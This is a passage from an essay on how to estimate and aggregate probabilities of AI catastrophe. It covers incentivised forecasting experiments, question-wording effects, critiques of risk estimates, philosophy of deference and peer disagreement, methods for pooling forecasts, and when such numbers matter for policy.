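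Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger with three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer, whichever it is, so they could all answer zero and win. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and expect it to lead everyone to the same answer, they have to do it too.

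A more general model describes a forecaster who cares partly about being right and partly about the prize. Let *T* be their best estimate of the truth, and *O* the average answer they expect from the others. If *a* measures how much they care about the truth and *b* how much they care about the prize, their best forecast is

(*aT* + *bO*) / (*a* + *b*)

In the model, each person's only information is a separate, unbiased clue about the truth. Their best guess at everyone else's clues is therefore their own clue, so *O* equals *T* and the honest forecast is also the most profitable one.

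People forecasting AI catastrophe have mostly read the same essays and published estimates, so they are not in that position. Suppose a forecaster has private reasons to think the risk is 10%, but knows that everyone on the other team has seen a published median of 0.38%. The forecaster should expect the other team to stay fairly close to 0.38%, and will have an incentive to lower their own forecast towards it to win the prize. Someone with a private estimate of one in a million would have the same incentive to raise theirs.

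Karger and colleagues recognise this problem with private information and suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same obscure article, the chance that nobody finds it is only 0.5%. But a person who finds it must also persuade enough teammates to move the median, so a large team helps less than it seems to. Karger and colleagues also discuss forecasters who expect their colleagues to be biased, who put in little effort, or who have a friend on the other team. Their remedies include anonymous teams and prizes for good written reasoning.

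### Two tests of the method

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues had 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and new COVID-19 cases in India. They told one group that prizes would go to the people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes, and another that prizes would go to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. A third group had an equal chance of a prize whatever they answered.

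The two groups with a reason to be accurate did about equally well on the main measure, and both beat the third group. The group predicting the superforecasters did slightly worse on a second measure, which also took account of the ranges people gave. This is good evidence that the method makes people try. But recent figures were available for all ten questions, and both participants and superforecasters could use them to get near the truth, whereas no such figures exist for human extinction by AI.

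The second test came closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how many fewer would die under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies similarly for 2020, with a correlation of 0.83.

Their agreement did not make them accurate. Their median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was nearly 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but 317,000 people had died by the end of September. They ranked a strict three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy. Several later studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, though most real orders were less strict than the one they ranked. Their low ranking for a ban on large gatherings proved more accurate.

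In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, though they estimated the difference at only about 15% on average.

In their later paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues accept that the method's gains might be modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead, but argue that it could still save a great many lives. This seems sensible, since the method gives people a reason to think hard about questions nobody can yet settle.

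### When 23% was not a probability

Questions about other people's opinions can also confuse the people who report the answers. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP on 10 November 2025, it announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. But the institute had described three scenarios and asked what percentage of LEAP's panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was.

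Two experts with very different beliefs could both answer 23%. One might think there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that the whole panel will recognise it, and a 77% chance that nobody on the panel will choose "rapid". The other might be certain that progress will be hard to classify and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". The second expert sees no chance that most of the panel will choose it. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote may mean that the candidate is almost certain to win.

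After readers on an effective altruism forum pointed this out, the institute changed its report by early December to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. A clearer question would be how likely it is that more than half the panel will choose that scenario. LEAP later asked a question of this form about AGI: when would most of the panel agree that it exists?

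### One in twenty, or one in 15 million

A question's wording can change an estimate by more than any gap between experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's report on the XPT describes the "1 in X" experiment that AI Impacts discussed in defending its own survey. At first, 912 college graduates gave a median 5% chance that humanity would be extinct by 2100.

The institute then questioned people from the same sample again. This time, they first saw ten example probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning in a lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. They gave their answers by filling in the missing number in "1 in X".

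| Public's median estimate for 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X" | First estimate divided by second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The first answer makes extinction more likely than throwing a double six, and the second makes it less likely than a given baby becoming president. Most of these people probably had no number in mind and produced one that suited the form of the question. Percentages suggest whole numbers from 1 to 99, while the examples suggested that a rare event should have a chance of one in hundreds of thousands or less. Because the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

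A change of format probably has less influence on experts who have thought about extinction for years, and on superforecasters who use probabilities all the time. But the effect on the public was so large that even a thousandth of it, a factor of 750, would reduce the AI experts' estimate from 3% to 1 in 25,000. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* listed better ways of asking for low probabilities among five subjects for the institute's future research.

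### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on any of these figures. They think a state that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification they can examine, and that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways.

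Car insurers estimate risk by counting similar past cases, but forecasters can't do this for extinction by AI because nothing in the past is much like it. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are weak evidence about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that extrapolating from deaths already caused by AI would fail too, because there have been few and they involved present technology rather than the systems people fear.

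A forecaster can also calculate from a theory. For example, astronomers use thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur. They use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much energy would darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will control it.

That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point out that a quarter of the XPT's AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero. Such judgements might still deserve trust if the forecasters had a good record on similar questions, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record can show skill at estimating very small risks.

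To show why, they imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, it would take about a trillion questions to have a 95% chance that the better forecaster gets the better Brier score. That number is misleading, because much of it is due to luck in which questions each forecaster gets. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough. Looking only at rare events would be easier still. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the 1% is probably too high, because if it were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of none happening.

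A researcher could test who exaggerates small risks, as long as those kinds of risks come up often. Someone who passed that test on coups and floods might still be wrong about AI. The main obstacle to judging forecasters on this question is that an AI catastrophe is so different from everything else on which they have a record, as Narayanan and Kapoor also argue.

They give several reasons why published estimates may be too high. One is the self-selection of people who work on AI. They also suggest that some worried people treat a high estimate as a sign of commitment. Finally, they argue that the logarithmic score, another common scoring rule, encourages unsure people to answer near the top of their range, because a forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty if the event happens. But someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or one in a million should say about 5% whatever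 the scoring rule, because the average of the two is the correct probability given those beliefs.

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

They accept that people can put probabilities on unique events, but their main point is that the estimates for AI catastrophe have too little evidence behind them. Some critics missed this and took them to be rejecting probabilities for unique events altogether. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning.

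Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus and had helped to analyse the XPT, defended the use of such probabilities in policy in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). A post that says AI "could" be catastrophic can never be wrong, whereas numbers let readers track who predicts AI progress well, which Hickman counts as a form of accountability. Narayanan and Kapoor also think forecasts of AI milestones are useful, as long as the milestone is meaningful. They agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but only because the question defined this as doing well in graduate exams. Checking such forecasts of AI progress does not test anyone's forecast of harm.

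A reader who commented under the essay made a better objection. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, they cannot be confident of this. They answer that people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof. Many people would accept that as a political principle, but it does not make the risk small, and a government that does nothing is also taking a risk of uncertain size.

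Another reader pointed out that a single probability of doom combines the danger with people's response to it. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for the earth, people would probably try to deflect it. Someone who expected them to succeed could give a low probability of disaster, even though deflecting the asteroid would still be necessary. An AI researcher may likewise give a low estimate because they expect governments and companies to take the problem seriously.

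Karger and colleagues propose a way to estimate a policy's expected effect. Forecasters estimate the chance of a disaster as things stand, then again assuming that a government adopts the policy immediately, and the difference is the expected effect. The word "immediately" matters because governments often act when things are already going badly. If the question leaves out the timing, even forecasters who think masks save lives may predict more deaths with a mask mandate than without one. Similarly, strict AI laws may be most likely after a terrifying accident.

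Officials can also make some decisions without an exact probability. If a precaution would remove a risk entirely and costs a thousandth as much as the disaster would, it is worth taking whenever the risk is above 0.1%. The XPT's superforecasters, who put the risk at 0.38%, and its AI experts, who put it at 3%, would both support it. If the precaution costs a fiftieth as much as the disaster, the risk must be above 2%, so only the experts would support it, and the decision would depend on estimates that nobody yet knows how to check.

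## How much should a non-expert defer, and to whom?

Officials, investors and people choosing a career can't check anyone's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe, but many of them have to act on one. Most will defer to somebody, which means moving their own probability towards another person's because that person holds it. The philosopher Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts* how a novice with no time to become an expert can choose sensibly between two experts who disagree.

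A novice who doesn't know the answer to a question can often still find out whether someone else is in a position to know it. In one of Goldman's examples, you are in a parked car with your eyes shut while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You would normally believe them, but not if you opened your eyes and saw that they were wearing a blindfold. For disputes between experts, Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments on each side, how many other experts agree, credentials and ratings from other experts, interests and biases, and track records.

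### Arguments, credentials, interests and track records

Experts' arguments usually depend on statements that only another expert can check, but a novice can still see whether each expert answers the other's objections. If one answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows the subject better. Goldman warns that the speed and polish of the replies are weaker signs, because a coach can teach both.

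Many of the arguments about AI catastrophe are in plain language, so a novice can reject some of the bad ones. But both sides still have replies to each other's arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a 2023 project in which eleven sceptics debated eleven people concerned about AI. It found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Someone watching that debate could not have told which group knew more.

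Credentials show that examiners or employers think a person has mastered the methods and basic facts of a field. Nobody awards them for predicting AI catastrophe, and people with the most closely related credentials disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun has dismissed the danger.

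Interests can distort experts' conclusions a great deal. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Knowing about experts' interests helps a novice most when only one of the experts has something to gain. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what to do when all of them may have interests. With AI, every group has some reason to lean one way, so a novice has grounds to trust everyone a little less but can rarely tell from their interests whom to trust more.

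Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about whom to trust. Only someone with special knowledge can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone there on the day can check by looking up. After enough correct predictions, a novice can be sure that astronomers know something, without learning any astronomy. Novices can now check forecasts of AI progress in the same way, so a forecaster's record is good evidence of whether to trust them on AI progress, but much weaker evidence of whether to trust them on catastrophe.

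A novice can also check whether someone's past reasoning was sound at the time. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* does this for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI since the early 2000s. It argues that nobody should have been very confident then that AI would suddenly shoot past human ability, because the arguments had significant gaps. Such checks can be done before the outcome is known, but they take a lot of work and people dispute the results. Ben Garfinkel, who wrote the essay, later conceded that another of its examples had a more favourable reading.

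Some philosophers doubt that non-experts have much reason to defer to experts. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts judging under uncertainty do little better than novices and have much the same biases. That is too strong as a general rule, since undergraduates did much worse than the experts in Tetlock's study of political forecasts, but it is closer to the truth for questions nobody has had practice answering.

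### Why numbers add so little

Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show when a second expert's agreement is worth anything. Let H be a claim, and suppose that experts X and Y both believe it. Their agreement multiplies the odds of H by

[P(X believes H if H is true) / P(X believes H if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X if H is false)]

Suppose expert X would believe claim H 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. X's belief in H then multiplies the odds by 4, which takes a novice from 50% to 80%. If expert Y is equally reliable and reached the same view independently, Y's belief multiplies the odds by 4 again, and the novice should be at 94%. If Y believes whatever X believes, Y's belief multiplies the odds by only 1, and the novice should stay at 80%.

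Y's opinion adds something only if Y would sometimes catch X's mistakes, and so would agree with X less often when X is wrong. If Y agrees with X 40% of the time whether X is right or wrong, Y's opinion adds nothing. If Y agrees 90% of the time when X is right and 60% of the time when X is wrong, Y's agreement multiplies the odds that X is right by 1.5, and a novice who was 80% confident in X should now be 86% confident.

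The same problem affects averages. Gregory Lewis, who has worked on catastrophic biological risks, compares people to cheap thermometers in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). The average of a hundred readings has about a tenth of the error of one reading, but only if the thermometers err independently. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*, then *n* people are worth only

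*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred people are worth about two, and a million people are worth no more than that. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred people are worth about five.

Nobody has measured this correlation for AI catastrophe, but it is probably high. The people who give estimates have mostly read the same essays, and many know each other. In the XPT, a biologist who had little to add on AI followed the other participants' forecasts. The thousands of machine-learning researchers who answered AI Impacts' surveys are less closely connected, but they answered the same questions in the same format, which may have pushed their answers in the same direction.

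Deference also makes people's opinions less independent. In Lewis's example, Adam thinks a claim is 80% likely, while Beatrice and Charlie each think it is 40% likely, so the average is 53%. But if Beatrice first moves halfway towards Adam and reports 60%, Charlie will calculate an average of 60%, which counts Adam's opinion one and a half times. Lewis suggests that people keep two numbers, one based on the evidence alone and one that also accounts for other people's opinions. The first is more useful to everyone else, but people who publish estimates of AI risk rarely say which one they are giving.

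### When equals disagree

Philosophers have mostly studied a simpler problem, in which two people with the same evidence and equally good judgement reach different conclusions. They call such people epistemic peers. In an example from David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their equal shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident in their answer, since either could have made the mistake.

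Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. If you gave your own more weight, you would conclude that you were probably right whenever you disagreed with a peer. After many disagreements, you would decide that you were the better judge without ever having checked who was right, which is absurd.

Elga also explains what to do when two people are not equals. As Sherman describes the rule, you should weight your own view by how likely you would have thought you were to be right in such a disagreement, before you worked through the question or heard the other person's answer. At one extreme is someone whose judgement you trust completely, whom Elga calls a guru. You should believe what a guru would believe if they also had any evidence that only you have.

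Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects that equal weight ignores what the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 20% likely. One person reads it correctly and says 20%, while a peer misreads it and says 80%. Equal weight would move both to 50%, but Kelly thinks the peer has more reason to move. If both misread the evidence, one saying 70% and the other 90%, equal weight would make 80% a reasonable belief just because they made similar mistakes. Kelly had defended standing firm in an earlier paper, but by 2010 he held that a peer's opinion is evidence, which people should weigh together with the evidence they started with.

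Kelly's objection is good, but a person who has made a mistake usually feels as sure as one who hasn't. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* maintains that something close to equal weight must be correct. The choice between these views is easier for a novice, who can't read the evidence and so can't tell which expert misread it. A novice has only the experts' opinions and whatever they know about the experts. Kelly's view matters more to a reader who has studied the arguments about AI closely and might reasonably give their own reading some weight.

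### Modesty and its critics

Lewis goes further than most philosophers and argues that your own conviction should count for no more than that of any one peer. Suppose Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, an equally good judge, is 40% sure. An outsider who knows nothing about the tree should average the two and say 60%. If Adam and Beatrice have the same argument about ten thousand trees, averaging will have a smaller error than always leaning towards the same person. Lewis concludes that Adam and Beatrice should average their estimates too. Where real experts exist, Lewis says a novice should ignore their own opinion in favour of the experts', just as someone with an atomic clock should ignore a sundial.

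Anyone who wants to overrule the experts has to answer Lewis's question, "How are you better?" Economists may have ideological biases, but amateurs who write about economics probably have them too, and know less economics. Lewis thinks that even successful contrarians are wrong more often than not, though they are right more often than chance would predict.

In the best-known reply, the 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky argues that institutions sometimes reward experts for something other than being right, and that outsiders can sometimes tell when this is happening. His main example is the Bank of Japan, which he and several economics bloggers had criticised for keeping money too tight. He thinks Japan's growth after the bank changed its policy showed that the critics were right.

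Yudkowsky also argues that modest people ignore what they know about themselves. People are asleep for about a third of their lives, and dreamers usually think they are awake. If you considered only the fact that you think you are awake, you would have to give a probability of about a third to being asleep, but you know much more than that. Similarly, he thinks someone who has studied how judgement goes wrong and practised avoiding the mistakes shouldn't treat themselves as average among people who trust their own thinking. The argument is less convincing for contrarians, because being right about an unpopular theory may feel just like being wrong about one, while being awake is very different from dreaming.

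Yudkowsky's strongest point is that a modest person still has to choose whom to defer to. Most people in the world believe in God, so someone who deferred to everyone equally would have to believe too. Lewis gives theism a 10% chance, mainly because believers did not reach their belief independently and well-informed people are more often atheists. Those may be good reasons, but they are Lewis's own judgements, and Lewis accepts that everyone needs some of their own to start with.

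Another problem with modesty is that it apparently requires people to give up Lewis's view, since few philosophers accept one that strong. Lewis makes an exception for beliefs about modesty. Elga had defended a similar exception in *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2010), under which people compromise on most subjects but not on how to handle disagreement.

Lewis and Yudkowsky disagree less in practice than their slogans suggest. In *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, the book's closing chapter, Yudkowsky calls both modesty and immodesty bad heuristics because people who use either tend to overcorrect. In a comment under his essay, Lewis wrote that the Bank of Japan argument had come from a recognised authority, but he credited Yudkowsky's circle with one big success, on AI. The circle did take advanced AI seriously much earlier than most experts, though nobody knows yet whether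 it is also right about catastrophe.

Modesty gives little guidance on AI catastrophe because the candidate experts disagree so much. In such cases, Lewis advises having little confidence in any answer, which applies as much to an estimate of 0.1% as to one of 99%.

### Who counts as an equal?

The friends with the restaurant bill know they are equally reliable because they have compared hundreds of sums. Elga pointed out that many real disagreements don't allow this kind of check. He imagines Ann and Beth, friends who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about many related moral and factual questions, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of those too. To judge Beth's reliability fairly, Ann would have to set aside everything connected with the dispute, which would leave her too little to judge by.

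The dispute about AI has the same structure. The sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 project disagree partly about how far to trust long arguments about the future, and you would need to settle that question to decide which group judges AI risk better.

Elga concludes that Ann need not treat Beth as a peer. This follows from his rule, but it lets people on both sides of a deep disagreement dismiss each other. A non-expert who has no firm opinion on the related questions is better placed than Ann, because they have no reason to think that either side is wrong about most of them. They should give both sides substantial weight and check how much their conclusion changes when they vary the weights.

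### Ten per cent or 1.7 per cent

In *Higher-order evidence, reliability, and peer disagreement*, D'Qrill imagines a minister who receives probabilities from a dozen experts and has to settle on one number. The minister knows how reliable each expert is but nothing else about the question. With AI catastrophe, the minister doesn't know even how reliable the experts are, and the answer depends heavily on how the minister combines their figures.

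The concerned group in the 2023 project ended with a median of 20%, and the sceptics with 0.12%. The plain average is

(20% + 0.12%) / 2 = 10.06%

Another common method is to average the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 20% is 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, and 0.12% is 0.0012/0.9988, or about 0.0012. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

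√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173

Odds of 0.0173 are a probability of 0.0173/1.0173, or about 1.7%. The two methods start from the same forecasts and give answers that differ by a factor of six.

The case for the plain average is that it follows from the rules of probability if one group has the right picture of the world and you can't tell which. You then have a 50% chance of facing a 20% risk and a 50% chance of facing a 0.12% risk, which makes your overall risk 10.06%.

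One reason to use odds is that the plain average almost ignores the lower figure. If the sceptics had said one in a million instead of 0.12%, a very different claim, the average would still be 10%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.05%. The geometric mean also gives the same answer whether you combine the forecasts before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose everyone learns something that is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if none is. The concerned group moves from 20% to 50% and the sceptics from 0.12% to 0.48%. The geometric mean gives 6.5% either way, while the plain average gives 31% if you combine the forecasts before the evidence arrives and 25% if you combine them after.

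Defenders of the plain average can explain this difference. The concerned group had thought such news more likely, so its weight should rise from 50% to about 61% when the news arrives. With the new weights, the average is 31% either way.

The geometric mean also gives a lot of weight to very small estimates, and a single estimate of zero makes the combined estimate zero. This is a serious drawback when the format of a question can so greatly change the small probabilities people give.

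The geometric mean of the odds seems to work better on ordinary forecasting questions. It outscored the other method when Jaime Sevilla, who later co-founded Epoch AI, compared the two on resolved Metaculus questions in 2021. But few forecasters on such questions are as far apart as 20% and 0.12%, or disagree for the same reasons as the people who gave those figures.

Sometimes neither method works. In a puzzle that Lewis takes from the programmer Hal Finney, someone tosses two coins. You see that one is heads, another person sees that the other is heads, and each of you puts the chance that both are heads at 50%. Any average of your answers is also 50%. But once you hear each other's answers, you can both be certain that both coins are heads, because anyone who had seen tails would have said zero.

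Finney's two people have different evidence. The participants in the 2023 project had shared most of theirs and still had different pictures of the world, which favours the plain average. But the average then depends on how likely each picture is to be right:

| Weight on the concerned group | Plain average | Geometric mean of the odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.7% |
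| 90% | 18% | 13% |

Someone who trusts the sceptics nine times as much as the concerned group, and takes a simple weighted average of their estimates, should still put the risk at about 2%, far above the sceptics' own figure.

### Weighting people by test results

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method of deciding how much weight to give each expert by testing them, and described it in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Researchers have used it to estimate the effects of nuclear accidents, the danger from volcanoes and the melting of ice sheets.

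The organiser mixes the real questions with test questions from the same field, whose answers the organiser knows but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, judging that the true value has a 5% chance of being below the low figure and a 5% chance of being above the high one. If an expert is well calibrated, the true values for 20 test questions should include about one below the low figure, nine between the low and middle figures, nine between the middle and high figures, and one above the high figure.

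The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least this badly by luck. An expert scores 1 if the true values fall in exactly the expected pattern, about 0.1 if three fall below the expert's ranges, three above and the rest are evenly divided, and about 0.0001 if five fall below and five above. The organiser multiplies this by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, to discourage uselessly wide ones. The organiser then takes a weighted average of the forecasts, giving no weight to experts whose calibration is too poor.

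Critics, including Robert Clemen in 2008, have questioned whether these weights still beat equal weights on new questions. Abigail Colson and Cooke later reported that the weights did better in most of the studies they re-examined.

Using the method on AI catastrophe would require test questions that draw on the same knowledge as the real question, and nobody has such test questions about catastrophes. The XPT's resolved questions are a rough substitute. Based on all of them, experts and superforecasters would get similar weights. Based on the AI questions alone, experts would get more weight, but those questions mostly tested one thing.

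Organisers could write better test questions for parts of the problem. They could ask safety researchers to estimate how often a particular test catches a model that engineers have secretly trained to misbehave, then check the answers against a company's unpublished results. They could ask historians to estimate how many months governments took to act after accidents in obscure industries. But while twenty such questions can show that someone's ranges are much too narrow, they can't show whether a very small probability, such as 0.1%, should have been 1%.

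### When does the number matter?

People who disagree about a probability can still agree about what to do. One sceptic in the 2023 project argued that the response should be the same whether the chance of most of humanity dying is 1% or 25%. Another wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Even the low estimates probably justify cheap measures, such as testing new models for dangerous abilities and requiring companies to report accidents.

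The opposing view is that serious restrictions are expensive, so the number matters. A long ban on more capable AI would delay new medicines and economic growth, and would give governments powers they might misuse. Most policies would also remove only part of the risk. A policy is worth its cost if

probability of catastrophe × share of the risk removed > cost of the policy / cost of the catastrophe

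Suppose a policy would remove a tenth of the risk and cost 0.5% as much as the catastrophe would. It is worth adopting only if the risk is above 5%, so someone who puts the risk at 25% should support it and someone who puts it at 1% should not. The method of combining forecasts also determines whether the policy is worthwhile, since one method gives 10% and another gives 1.7%. So the sceptic was right only about cheap measures. People who count all future generations among the victims will set the cost of a catastrophe much higher, and will find many more policies worthwhile at 1%.

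Researchers have another reason to separate belief from action. If everyone only deferred, nobody would discover that the experts were wrong. So a researcher can reasonably spend years on a route to catastrophe that they think is unlikely, or on an argument for safety that most of their colleagues reject. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who keeps working on his own theories but thinks he should follow the consensus if someone made him dictator.

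### Deferring part by part

Lewis also considers a weaker kind of modesty, in which you work out for yourself which considerations matter and how they fit together, but defer to other people on how much each one counts. His example is space travel. Astronomers and rocket engineers agreed about the acceleration a spacecraft would need. But someone who asked astronomers whether space travel was possible would also have been relying on them to judge whether anyone could build a rocket to produce that acceleration, which they knew little about.

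The same approach to AI catastrophe divides the question among different people:

| Question | Whom to give most weight | Main reason for caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can people build very powerful AI? | Machine-learning researchers, including company staff | Few people join the field if they think it is impossible |
| When? | Specialists and forecasters with good recent scores on AI questions | Most of them have been too slow |
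| Would it act against people? | Safety researchers who run experiments, read alongside their critics in machine learning | Nobody has tested systems much more capable than people |
| Could it kill on a huge scale? | Specialists in viruses, nuclear weapons and computer security | Each knows only some of the routes |
| Would people prevent it? | Historians, political scientists and superforecasters | They have no past case of a danger like this one |

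This division shows where a non-expert doesn't need to choose a side. For example, the sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 project both gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of being developed by 2100. This division also keeps people from deferring to experts on questions outside the experts' fields.

Whether AI would act against people remains the hardest question, because no group has a track record on it and the answer can determine the overall risk estimate. If a safety researcher puts the chance at 50% and a critic puts it at 1%, a reader who defers to the right people on everything else still faces a fiftyfold range, but knows which question causes it.

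Combining different people's answers can also go wrong if they have different futures in mind. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, there is a 40% chance that dangerous systems appear and a 50% chance that people fail to control them, for a risk of 20%. If it is slow, both chances are 10%, for a risk of 1%. The overall risk is the average of the two, 10.5%. But a reader who asks one expert for the average chance of dangerous systems (25%) and another for the average chance of failure (30%), then multiplies them, gets only 7.5%. This is too low because dangerous systems and failure to control them are both more likely when progress is fast. The reader can avoid this mistake by asking every specialist about the same future, for example by telling historians how quickly AI is supposed to improve before asking how governments would respond.
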